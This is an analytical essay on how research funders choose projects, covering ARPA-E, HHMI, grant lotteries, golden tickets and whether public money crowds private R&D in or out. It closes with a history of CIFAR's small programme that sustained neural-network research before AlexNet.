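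Applicants to ARPA-E send in short concept papers, and the agency encourages some of them to write full proposals. Outside experts score and comment on these, the applicants reply, and the programme director recommends which to fund. The head of the agency makes the formal decision and nearly always follows the recommendation. BEEST, its battery programme, divided $35 million among ten teams, whose work included new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. The teams were trying different ways to meet the same target, and the programme needed only one of them to succeed.

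Each team also negotiates milestones. The Department of Energy (2025) describes these as a way to move money quickly towards the most promising technologies. *INSIGHT ISSUE 2* (2022), a magazine from the cable maker Prysmian, quotes Congress's instruction to start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure" those that miss their milestones. But directors also extend projects. In Goldstein and Kearney's data, the average project was planned to last 2.2 years but ran for 2.7, and received 11% more money than first agreed.

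### What ARPA-E's directors chose

ARPA-E collects reviews but doesn't have to follow them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare the directors' choices with those a simple ranking would have produced. They used the agency's records of 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which it selected 31%. Each proposal had an average of three reviews, scored on a five-point scale.

Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded if directors had simply taken the proposals with the best average scores. Goldstein and Kearney call these projects "promoted". In a programme that funded ten projects, for example, a promoted project was one that scored outside the top ten. Picking at random would have made about 69% of the projects promoted, so the directors gave the reviews some weight. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared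 with 47 if directors had taken only the top scorers. Scores for scientific merit and potential impact predicted selection, while scores for the team's qualifications and management plan made little or no difference.

ARPA-E's directors also favoured proposals that divided reviewers, especially those with at least one enthusiast. Suppose reviewers give one proposal 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 and another 7, 7 and 7. An agency that ranks proposals by average score would fund the second, which averages 7 against the first's 6.7, while an agency that ranks them by highest score would fund the first. At ARPA-E, a high top score helped a proposal, and a low bottom score did it no clear harm. The preference for a high top score held up when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the preference for disagreement in general is less certain because it lost statistical significance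 in that test.

The reviewers' written comments also mattered a little. At the same average score, directors were more likely to fund a proposal that reviewers had called "creative". Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 such words, including "novel" and "risky", and only "creative" had a clear link with selection, so the result could be luck. Reviewers did give higher scores when they used the word "risky". They may have adapted to an agency that says it wants risky ideas.

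In interviews, nine current and former staff gave two further explanations for the directors' choices. Directors want several technical approaches in each programme, and an outside reviewer who sees only a handful of proposals can't judge what one more would add to the programme. Directors' personal tastes also differ, as some mix safe and risky projects while others want only risky ones. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't measure either influence, so the only evidence that directors deliberately diversify is what staff said.

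### Whether ARPA-E's projects did better

Finally, Goldstein and Kearney found that promoted projects were about as likely as the others to produce a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial progress, such as private investment. But the margins of error are wide. Promoted projects were 2.6 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, but the data are compatible with anything from roughly 20 points less likely to 25 points more likely. When Goldstein and Kearney defined promotion by a project's lowest score instead of its average, promoted projects were 14 points less likely to lead to an application.

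Nobody knows what the rejected high scorers would have done with the money. The comparison therefore suggests that the directors' unorthodox choices held up against their orthodox ones, but it can't show that directors beat a panel. Five or six years is also too short to see whether a few of the promoted projects become very valuable, which is the main reason to fund them. (Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.)

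Two reviews by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were favourable. One of them, *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), linked the agency's willingness to take risks to its directors' autonomy. The committee saw clear progress but thought it too early to expect ARPA-E to have met its goals. According to MIT Technology Review's *Scientific panel concludes ARPA-E is working*, about a quarter of the agency's projects had raised further money by then, about half had published and about 13% had patents.

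Such counts don't show how much of the research depended on the grants. The Independent's *Donald Trump’s plan to scrap key climate change research institute condemned* reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that too many early grants went to companies that already had private investment for similar technologies. If so, some of the research might have happened without the grants.

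The follow-up review, published in August 2026, compared companies that won awards with companies that applied and lost. The winners went on to have more patents and more follow-on funding, according to the Academies' news release, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026). Rejected applicants are a better comparison than energy companies in general because they also wanted the money and had an idea to propose. But directors try to choose the best companies, which might have done better even without a grant, and the release describes no adjustment for that. One standard solution is to compare narrow winners with narrow losers, but that is hard to do here because directors don't have to follow the scores, so no cutoff score separates winners from losers.

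Grist, a climate news site, reports that ARPA-E's $4 billion led to more than $20 billion in additional funding. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that companies that grew out of the agency's projects raised $15.2 billion in private equity. Both totals include money that investors might have provided anyway. ARPA-E paid for the National Academies' review. The Academies disclosed that one committee member is a partner in a firm that invests in technologies like those ARPA-E funds, and that another oversees staff who currently receive ARPA-E funding.

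The committee found a problem with ARPA-E's hiring, which has shifted towards late-career directors and people from national laboratories. A large majority of directors have never worked at a start-up. Because the design depends heavily on one person's judgement, an agency could keep all its rules and still become more cautious.

ARPA-E seems to draw researchers into new subjects. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won energy grants with similar scientists who didn't. After the award, the winners' papers moved closer to the grant's topic. The shift was largest for ARPA-E and smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls, which let researchers propose their own topics. Some winners may have applied because they were already planning to change topic, but a funder who wants people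 to work on a neglected approach probably still has to name it.

### Long appointments and exploratory grants

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, gives scientists long appointments instead of paying for particular projects. It doesn't ask for preliminary results, and it tolerates early failure. In 2011 the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones on grants from the National Institutes of Health. According to Franzoni and Veugelers's summary, the Howard Hughes scientists produced more novel work, with more hits and more flops.

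The Howard Hughes Medical Institute looks for bold people, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of its funding. Economists can match scientists on their citations and prizes, but not on the plans and temperament that impressed the institute's selectors. A biologist chosen for an audacious idea might have pursued it on an ordinary grant too, and then her later papers would look novel because of the selection, not the money. The appointments also differ from ordinary grants in several ways, including a longer term and less pressure for early results, and the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso raised this uncertainty themselves. A cleaner test would be to choose twice as many scientists as the institute could fund and assign the appointments by lottery.

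This evidence complicates the case for the ARPA model, because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute keeps funding researchers through early failures, while ARPA-E is supposed to act on them. The two policies may suit different kinds of work, because a battery team can measure its cost and energy density every year, while a biologist with an open question may have no such measure of progress.

Officials don't always use the freedom they have. The National Science Foundation once let its programme officers award small exploratory grants without outside review, but they spent only a fraction of what the rules allowed. This was presumably because an officer had to answer for a strange grant that failed, while nobody would notice a good idea that went unfunded. At ARPA-E, making such choices is the director's job. The agency is now trying something similar for exploratory research outside its established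 programmes. *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026) describes this initiative, which aims to speed up funding decisions. It began in December 2026, so it has no results yet.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, experts first remove the weak proposals, and then the funder draws lots to choose among some or all of the rest. Funders that have tried it include the Volkswagen Foundation and the Swiss and Austrian science funds, all case studies in RoRI's *The experimental research funders handbook*.

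Since 2019, Austria's 1000 Ideas programme has given grants of €50,000–175,000 for up to two years. The fund's board screens anonymous applications for plausibility and sufficient risk. A jury then selects the fundable ones, and the fund makes the final choice partly at random. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis. Applicants' past citations affected selection less than in the fund's ordinary grants, while novelty and work across disciplines affected it more. The winners' later citations also varied more. About a quarter of them said their projects had missed the original objectives, though most had no trouble publishing.

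Vingre attributes the change in selection to the lottery, but a lottery gives every proposal in it the same chance, so it can't favour novel ones. At most, it stops a panel from marking them down in the last round. Any active preference for novelty must come from other features, such as inviting risky ideas or hiding applicants' names. The Austrian fund adopted all these features together, so its results can't show the effect of adding a lottery to an ordinary competition.

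Awarding some grants by lottery might reduce bias only slightly. In simulations for *Reliability, bias and randomisation in peer review*, Hulkes, Brophy and Steyn (2025) found that randomisation could reduce bias but could also make decisions less reliable. Bias changed little when they randomised as much as real funders typically do. One likely reason is that most awards never enter the draw. If a funder makes 90 awards by ranking and 10 by lot, the reviewers' tastes still decide the 90.

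Funding projects entirely at random can work well in theory. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* simulates a funder choosing among projects on a landscape where each location is a project and its height represents the project's significance. On small landscapes, backing researchers with good records worked slightly better than random selection. On large ones, random selection worked far better, presumably because it funded projects in areas where nobody had yet succeeded, which is also where neglected approaches in AI lie. But the simulation leaves out experts who can spot hopeless proposals, and real funders nearly always use them.

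### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one panellist fund a proposal that the others would reject. Each panellist gets one per competition. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used tickets since 2017, and the Volkswagen Foundation uses them in some of its calls. In August 2026 a White House report recommended them to US agencies, and the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s technology directorate is already piloting them, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*. The NSF's 2027 budget request proposes wider trials and a 54% cut to the agency's funding, according to the American Institute of Physics.

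In one set of Swiss records, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one vote above the funding line, so reviewers would have plenty to rescue. It is harder to tell whether a lone supporter has noticed something that the rest of the panel missed. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* tests this on 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by ICLR, a leading AI conference. Each rule in the table picks extra papers equal to 10% of the number accepted that year. The middle column shows what each rule would choose from three proposals with scores of 7, 7, 7; 9, 9, 2; and 9, 4, 4.

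| Rule for choosing | Choice among the three proposals | ICLR papers' citation rank after two years, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 7, 7, 7 | 6.6 percentile points higher |
| Highest single score | 9, 9, 2 or 9, 4, 4 | 5.6 points higher |
| Most disagreement | 9, 9, 2 | 1.9 points higher, within the margin of error |
| Largest gap between the top two scores | 9, 4, 4 | 1.1 points lower, within the margin of error |

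The last rule, adjusted for the average score, comes closest to a golden ticket, and it did no better than chance. A conference with room for more papers would have done better by accepting the next ones in its existing ranking. The result doesn't contradict the ARPA-E evidence, because ARPA-E's directors tended to side with most of the reviewers as well as with the most enthusiastic one. They would have had more reason to fund the proposal with two nines than the one with a single nine.

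The test puts golden tickets at a disadvantage, though. No reviewer used a real ticket, and a reviewer who has only one might draw on knowledge that a score doesn't capture. The reviewers also judged finished papers, so they could already see whether the work had succeeded. Tickets are meant to find rare, very large successes, which an average citation rank can hide. Citations are a particularly poor measure for neglected approaches, because a good paper in a nearly empty field has few people to cite it.

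Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, notes that few proposals win only because of a ticket, so a funder testing real tickets may need many years to collect enough cases. Reviewers who choose before the panel meets may waste a ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway, while those who choose afterwards may hesitate to use one after hearing that everyone else dislikes the proposal. Some may never use their tickets, much as the National Science Foundation's officers left most of their exploratory money unspent. Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, in *Silicon Reviewers*, propose using AI agents to simulate panels and test tickets more quickly, but they have only outlined the method.

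### Paying in stages, and the evidence from AI

ARPA-E's directors clearly chose different projects from those reviewers ranked highest, and the Austrian programme probably did too. The Howard Hughes comparison is the best evidence that a funding design changed results, though it can't fully separate the effect of the design from that of the people funded. Only the ICLR test comes from AI research, and it involved no funding.

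None of these studies isolates the effect of milestones and early stopping, which could matter a great deal in AI. Suppose a funder has $20 million, a full project costs $5 million, and one approach in ten would work. Funding four full projects gives a 34% chance of at least one success. The funder could instead give ten teams $1 million each for a first stage, then $4 million more to at most two that do well. If the first stage always identifies the approaches that would work, the chance of success rises to 65%. If it identifies only a third of them, the chance falls to 29%, even if no bad approach gets through. Staging improves the odds here only if the first stage identifies at least 41% of the approaches that would work.

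A cheap first stage may miss many good approaches in AI, since small tests would have understated even the transformer's advantage. An AI programme might do better to set milestones for how quickly an approach improves with more computing power. The director would then have to pay for tests at several sizes, and so could fund fewer teams.

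## Econometric studies of how firms respond to public research money

Funding an unusual project may not make a field more varied, because firms adjust their own plans in response. Public money can add to private research if firms continue their own work, or expand it because the public results make it more worthwhile. It can replace private research if firms let the government pay for work they would have done anyway. It can also move people and money from one approach to another without changing the total amount of research.

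Suppose again that firms spend 98 units on chatbots and 2 on formal verification, and that the distance between the two approaches is 0.9. A government then spends 2 units of its own.

| What happens | Chatbots | Verification | Total | Diversity (Rao-Stirling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public money | 98 | 2 | 100 | 0.035 |
| Government funds verification and firms don't react | 98 | 4 | 102 | 0.068 |
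| Government funds verification and firms move their own 2 units to chatbots | 100 | 2 | 102 | 0.035 |
| Government funds verification and firms move 4 units from chatbots to join it | 94 | 8 | 102 | 0.130 |
| Government funds chatbots and firms add 10 more units | 110 | 2 | 112 | 0.032 |

Three of these outcomes have the same total of 102, so an economist looking only at total spending couldn't distinguish them. The last row has the largest total and the lowest diversity. A ministry would probably call it a success, since each unit of public spending attracted five units of private spending.

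### Why simple correlations mislead

Economists have mostly studied how public money affects the total amount firms spend on research. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of this work. They began with a simple model in which a firm ranks its possible projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next would earn less than the cost of financing it. A government contract can raise those returns, for example by paying for a laboratory that the firm also uses for its own projects, teaching its staff some new science, or signaling that the government will buy the finished product.

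Public money can also make a firm's potential projects less attractive. If a rival wins a government contract, the firm may give up its own project because it expects the rival to reach the market first. A firm that used to pay for preparatory research in the hope of winning contracts may let the government pay for that too. Officials can make this worse, because an agency under pressure to show a high success rate will favour projects with good commercial prospects, which firms would have been most willing to fund themselves. An agency that backs neglected approaches should displace less private research, because there is little to replace.

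Public and private research spending can rise together without one causing the other. A discovery such as gene-splicing can lead governments and firms to spend more at the same time, even if neither responds to the other. Governments also tend to give contracts to capable firms, which do plenty of research anyway. Private spending can also rise because researchers' wages rise. The economist Austan Goolsbee found that US public research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers. If a firm keeps the same 100 researchers and each costs 5% more, its wage bill for research grows by 5%, though it does no more research.

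David and colleagues collected 33 sets of results, and in 11 of them public money appeared to replace private money on balance. That pattern appeared in 9 of the 19 comparisons of firms or parts of firms, but in only 2 of the 14 comparisons of industries or whole countries. Shared opportunities and rising wages would produce such a gap because both raise spending across a whole industry, so the more favorable results for industries and countries deserve less trust.

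Some replacement of private research spending by public money may be welcome. The review describes work by Irwin and Klenow, who found that US semiconductor firms spent less of their own money on research after joining a government-supported consortium. They suggested that members no longer needed to duplicate each other's work. The effect on the diversity of research depends on what the firms did with the savings.

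Research since the review has more often found crowding in. The best studies use changes in public funding that were largely unrelated to how promising the research was.

### Defence budgets

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) used predicted changes in defence research spending to isolate the effect of government money, because wars and politics can raise a country's military research budget even when none of its industries has become more promising. Their data covered industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France.

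Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5% to 6% on average. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, and the additional research made industries more productive. This is strong evidence that public money does not simply replace private money.

These percentages are averages across many industries and can't simply be applied to AI, where firms spend so much more than governments. In an industry where the government and firms each spend $1 billion, an extra $100 million from the government would bring in $50–60 million from firms. If firms instead spent $10 billion, the same $100 million would bring in $500–600 million. Applied to AI, the formula implies that OpenAI alone would respond to a 10% rise in US federal AI research funding, about $420 million, by spending roughly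 another $1 billion, which is hard to believe.

### Medical grants and private patents

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Because each NIH institute funds applications in order of score, an application just above the cutoff is much like one just below it. For applications within 25 places of each cutoff, they calculated how much money each research area would have received if chance alone had decided which ones were funded. If ten applications on cell signalling in cancer fall in that range, about five should be funded. If seven are, the area receives extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise.

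"Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting" estimates that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private firms, or about one for every two or three grants. The margin of error runs from about zero to five patents. The count includes patents on related science even if they didn't cite NIH-funded papers, so the total would not have risen if firms had dropped one project for every project that the NIH made possible. But it could have risen even if firms cut their research budgets somewhat, for instance because NIH results showed them which ideas weren't worth pursuing. The study is therefore better evidence about what firms invented than about what they spent.

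Many of the patents were for other diseases. The same $10 million produced an estimated 1.4 patents in the disease area the grant was meant for and 2.2 in other areas. (These are separate estimates and don't add up to 2.7.) For example, a cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps people who work on ageing.

Nelson and Arrow would have expected such spillovers, but spillovers are less useful to a funder who wants to strengthen one particular approach. A grant for formal verification might produce a large set of machine-checked proofs that chatbot companies then use to train their models. Society would benefit, but firms could put most of the new private money into chatbots.

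The windfall method also can't show whether the prospect of funding persuades scientists to enter a neglected area and apply, because nobody knows about a windfall in advance. A funder who announced ten years of support for an approach might get a larger response, or at least a different one.

### Small firms and large ones

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme gives grants to small companies in two stages. The energy department's first-stage grants were $150,000 in recent years. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, so Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, could compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. The records run from 1995 to 2013 and cover two programmes, one for energy efficiency and renewable energy and one for fossil fuels, according to Howell's (2019) report for the department.

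A first-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, which is money from investors who buy shares in young companies. In an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell estimated that the chance rose from 10% to 19%. At $150,000 a grant, that is about $1.7 million of public money for each additional firm that raised venture capital. Winners also had more patents and more revenue.

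Howell found almost no measurable effect from the much larger second-stage grant, apart from a small increase in patents weighted by citations. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that nearly 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second-stage grant, and that the firms that did apply seem to have been a weaker group. An evaluation that looked only at the second stage, where most of the money went, would have missed the benefits of the first-stage grants.

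A first-stage grant might help because it pays for research, or because investors take it as a sign of quality. Howell thinks the second explanation is probably wrong. Santoleri et al. tested it directly in a similar European programme that gave some firms a "quality stamp" but no money. Those firms did no better afterwards.

An older study of the same American programme, by Scott Wallsten, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that grants crowded out firms' own research spending almost dollar for dollar. But his estimate rests on only 81 observations, all from publicly traded companies. Such companies can usually raise money for a project they like, whereas many of Howell's start-ups could not, and Howell found larger effects in firms that were short of money. Both results could therefore be right. They suggest that a grant to a large AI company would mostly save it money, while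 the same grant to a start-up or a university group is more likely to pay for research that wouldn't otherwise happen.

Start-ups with neglected approaches may still struggle after the grant ends. David and colleagues describe work by Josh Lerner, who found that these grants did little for firms' long-run growth except in areas where venture capitalists were already active. If investors share the large companies' doubts about an approach, a grant may produce a good prototype that nobody wants to fund. The grant might still help other companies. Cohen et al. (2026) write that the energy department's awards can stimulate related innovation by firms that didn't receive them.

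### Open calls and specified topics

Governments can influence the direction of research by telling applicants what to work on. The US Air Force used to do this in great detail. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* quotes one call to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force also began holding open competitions, in which companies proposed any technology they thought the Air Force could use.

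The Air Force ran open and conventional competitions at the same time, so *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) could compare narrow winners with narrow losers within each. The working-paper version measured success by venture capital, patents and later defence contracts from outside the small-business programme. Winning an open competition improved a company's results on these measures. Winning a conventional one did not, but it made a company more likely to win further small-business awards from the military, which suggests that the conventional programme was good at keeping its regular suppliers.

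Open competitions attracted younger and less established companies, which might have made better use of any grant, but Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness itself also helped. In a 2021 version of the paper, they report that even conventional awards encouraged innovation when the topic was less specific.

These results are evidence against very narrow calls, but they don't show that open calls produce a varied portfolio. Funding a tenth company to build a better drone could count as a success on every measure the team used. Companies also propose what they expect to sell, so the proposals to an open call reflect their existing interests. If 95 of every 100 good proposals to an open AI competition involved language models, an agency that judged on quality alone would give only one grant in 20 to other approaches.

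A funder could instead name a neglected approach and let applicants decide what to do with it. For example, a call for "new ways to prove software correct" would direct researchers to a field that needs them but let them choose which theorems to prove. The 2021 result on broad topics gives this idea some support.

### The price of changing a scientist's mind

Funders achieve little by naming a topic if no scientists want to work on it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how scientists' responses to NIH calls for applications on particular topics depended on the money on offer and the topic's similarity to their earlier work. Both mattered, but scientists gave far more weight to similarity, as a chart published by the American Economic Association shows.

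Myers concluded that getting scientists to change direction even slightly costs a lot. In the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that a funder had to offer a scientist four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference. At that price, $20 million would get 20 scientists to make a change of this size for one year. Moving an expert on neural networks into formal verification would presumably cost more, especially if an AI company were paying the expert's salary.

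In the draft, Myers judged that directed and undirected research offered about the same value for money at current levels. The scientists who pursued targeted grants seem to have been more productive, and he thought this might more than make up for the additional cost.

The estimate applies to people with established research programmes. A graduate student who hasn't yet chosen a speciality has much less to give up, and a researcher who already likes a neglected approach needs only a salary and equipment. A funder with a small budget can probably get more work on an approach by finding these people than by outbidding others for famous researchers.

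### Chinese police contracts

AI firms need data as well as money, and governments have a lot of data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts with police and other public security agencies. Some agencies could collect far more surveillance video than others, so their contracts gave companies much more data to train their software on. The researchers compared how companies' software output changed after contracts that provided more data and contracts that provided less.

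Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than those with data-poor ones. Both groups had won government work, so a general benefit from being a government supplier can't easily explain the difference. A program trained to recognise faces for the police can also recognise them for a shop or an office building. In an earlier version of the study, Beraja and colleagues (2021) found that companies with data-rich contracts also produced more software for the government.

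This is crowding in, but it closely resembles the case in the last row of the table. The contracts helped firms that already specialised in facial recognition, and the new products probably relied on the same methods as the old ones. In the 2021 version of their paper, Beraja and colleagues used a model to warn that a surveillance state's demand for AI might encourage growth while distorting innovation and drawing resources away from other uses. A contract could therefore crowd in research at the firm that wins it while crowding out research elsewhere. The model also allows for harm to civil liberties, which a measure of software output would not capture.

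In Liu and colleagues' patent data, national support for AI firms was associated with less novelty, which suggests a similar risk in other countries. The evidence is only correlational, but the study measures a kind of variety, which most of the stronger studies don't.

### Public money in a field where firms spend far more

According to figures cited by Azoulay and colleagues, the NIH paid for 28% of US medical research in 2008, and drug, biotechnology and device companies paid for 59%. The US government now spends less than a quarter as much on AI research as OpenAI alone spends on research and development. A study of the NIH therefore can't show how an AI grant programme would affect total private research, and any effect on that total would be very hard to detect.

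David and colleagues expect less crowding out when governments employ only a small share of researchers, because public hiring then has little effect on wages. This favours small budgets, but a neglected approach can have a tiny labour market of its own. If only 50 people know how to do the work, a funder who tries to hire 20 of them in a year will mostly raise their pay or take them from other employers. Paying to train more people first would avoid some of this, though it takes years.

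For a funder of neglected approaches, the more relevant comparison is with firms' spending on that approach. A grant of a few million dollars is tiny compared with spending on chatbots, but it could double the money for an approach that has almost none. The public share of funding for such an approach may be at least as large as in medicine, which would make the older studies more useful. Firms' reactions also matter more, because a company could triple its small verification team, or close it, with little effect on its budget.

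Firms can take years to respond. In another study that David and colleagues review, Andrew Toole found that drug companies' research spending rose six to eight years after an increase in public basic research. AI companies often move faster, as they did with the transformer, but a funder who checked after two years could easily conclude too soon that no company had responded.

Withdrawing public money may also affect firms' spending more than providing it does. Mansfield and Switzer interviewed research executives at a small sample of 25 firms about government funding for energy research. The executives estimated that an extra public dollar led their firms to spend another 6 cents of their own over two years, while the loss of a dollar led them to cut 44 cents over three. If AI firms respond the same way, a government that funds an approach and then stops could leave it with less private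 support than it had before.

Howell's method could test much of this in AI. An agency that ranked applicants for work on neglected approaches could follow those who narrowly won or lost funding, and record which approach each was using after five years. It would also need to check whether firms that never applied had taken up the neglected approaches or moved away from them.

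## CIFAR's support for neural networks before 2012

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) backed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and his allies when most of their field had given up on neural networks, now the dominant approach in AI. People who argue that a small, patient funder can change the course of AI usually cite this example. But CIFAR's programme was much smaller than some accounts claim, and the breakthrough of 2012 also depended on data and chips that CIFAR had no part in producing.

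Fraser Mustard, a physician, founded CIFAR in 1982 and imagined it as a "university without walls", according to The Economist's *The founding of Maple Valley* (2017). Its members keep their university jobs and meet regularly to work on a shared subject. The Canadian government pays for much of this, along with provinces, companies and donors.

Hinton joined CIFAR in 1987, when he moved from Carnegie Mellon University to the University of Toronto. He told CIFAR that he moved partly because it had offered him a fellowship. He was also uncomfortable that the US defence department funded most American AI research, according to Toronto Life, although he held a US Navy grant at the time.

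### Why neural networks looked like a poor bet

Hinton's Toronto colleague Graeme Hirst recalls, in Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story*, that most AI researchers in the 1980s thought neural networks "were going nowhere". Funding for them had already collapsed once. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes two rounds of disappointment. The networks of the late 1950s had only one layer and were too simple for hard problems, and nobody knew how to train deeper ones efficiently. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularised a solution called backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the network's error, calculating how a small change to each connection would affect that error.

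Neural networks worked well on small problems. Yann LeCun, who had spent a year as a researcher in Geoffrey Hinton's group, took the method to AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988 and built networks that read handwriting. At one point they read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. But the networks did badly on larger and more complex images. By 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a method with more elegant mathematics.

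The sceptics had seen serious attempts fail, which is usually the best evidence against an approach. Those attempts lacked scale. LeCun's 1998 network for reading documents had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while the network that convinced the field in 2012 had eight layers and 60 million. Nobody could have trained the larger network in 1998, so researchers had no way to show that size was the problem.

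### What the money bought

Hinton's first CIFAR fellowship ended in 1998, when he left for London to set up a neuroscience unit. He returned to Toronto in 2001 and became a fellow again in 2004, so CIFAR's support for him had a gap of about six years.

The best record of the later funding is the year-by-year list of grants in Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). In 2003 CIFAR gave Hinton $10,000 to write a proposal for the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme. It awarded the programme $2.5 million for five years in 2004 and another $2.5 million in 2009, for a total of about $5 million over ten years, presumably in Canadian dollars.

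Press accounts often put the funding at $10 million over ten years, which may include costs that CIFAR paid outside these grants. Other accounts say $10 million a year, which is almost certainly wrong. According to Industry Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013), a federal grant of $25 million made up about a third of CIFAR's revenue over the five years to 2012. CIFAR therefore had around $15 million a year for all its programmes, and $10 million a year for neural networks would have been two-thirds of that.

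CIFAR could support the programme on half a million dollars a year because it didn't pay for laboratories or full salaries. According to an evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), the government department that funds CIFAR, members usually receive a relatively small sum, their universities and other funders cover most of their research, and CIFAR pays for two or three meetings a year. Outside experts review each programme every five years before CIFAR renews it. The neural network programme therefore had to pass a review before its success in 2012, though it had some promising results by the time of the review.

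Hinton's CV lists 17 CIFAR workshops and seven five-day summer schools between 2004 and April 2012. More than half of the workshops took place in December in the city hosting NIPS, a leading conference on neural networks, and many members had probably travelled there for the conference anyway. The first summer school, in 2005, had 28 places, which CIFAR awarded competitively (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Early members included LeCun, by then at New York University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Ng.

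CIFAR paid people who already believed in the approach to spend time together, which is much cheaper than persuading sceptics to change fields. It may also have helped that Mel Silverman, the official who recommended the programme, was a physician and not a computer scientist, because evaluators from outside a subject gave proposals higher scores in the medical school experiment on peer review.

### From the programme to AlexNet

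In 2006, two years after the programme began, Hinton and his co-authors published papers showing how to train deep networks one layer at a time. Each layer learned to represent the patterns in the layer below without labelled examples, and the researchers then adjusted the whole network together. The papers revived interest in deep networks, but it is hard to tell how much CIFAR contributed to them. Hinton wrote the best known of them with his own current and former students, using a training method he had published in 2002. Conversations at the workshops may have helped, but that can't be determined from the list of authors.

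In 2009, Hinton's group used Nvidia's graphics chips to train a network to recognise speech. Nvidia had released CUDA, which let people program those chips for purposes other than graphics, in late 2006. For thirty years, speech recognition systems had mostly relied on a statistical method called Gaussian mixture models. Research groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM showed that deep networks were significantly more accurate, and Google put one into its Android phone software. The 2017 government evaluation lists this among CIFAR's results, though the companies did much of the work of proving it at scale.

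In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, the network whose results convinced the rest of the field. They entered it in a competition to label photographs from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her team had assembled at Princeton and Stanford. The competition used 1.4 million of ImageNet's 14 million labelled images, in 1,000 categories. AlexNet's first five guesses included the right label for 85% of the images, ten percentage points more than the previous year's winner achieved.

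AlexNet used a version of the design LeCun had developed at Bell Labs. The team trained it on two Nvidia cards made for video games, without the layer-by-layer method of 2006. The programme's early papers are therefore linked to AlexNet mainly through the researchers who had kept working on deep networks and the students who had learned to train them by the time the data and chips arrived.

Companies showed only mild interest in neural networks before 2012. Hinton's CV lists a combined $134,500 in research gifts from Microsoft and Google between 2007 and 2012. In 2013 Google awarded him and four colleagues $1 million for research and paid $44 million for the small company he had formed with two of his students.

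### What might have happened without CIFAR

Hinton's grants show that many funders besides CIFAR paid for his research. The table leaves out the smaller grants. NSERC is the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada.

| Funder | Period | Support |
|---|---|---|
| System Development Foundation (US) | 1982–85 | US$462,000 for research on networks of neuron-like processors |
| US Office of Naval Research | 1986–87 | US$395,000, shared with a colleague, for research on learning in such networks |
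| NSERC | From 1987 | Regular research grants, including about $1.1 million for 2002–12 |
| Gatsby Foundation (UK) | 1998–2008 | £10 million for the neuroscience unit in London, which Hinton led until 2001 |
| Canada Research Chair | Seven years from 2002 | $1.4 million |
| CIFAR | 2004–14 | $5 million for the whole programme |

When the programme began, Hinton's chair and main NSERC grant brought in $321,000 a year for him alone, while CIFAR's $500,000 a year was shared among researchers in several countries. Without CIFAR, he would probably still have had a job, students and equipment. He also worked on neural networks throughout the years when he wasn't a fellow. The programme is more likely to have mattered because it supported contact between research groups, which no ordinary research grant was paying for.

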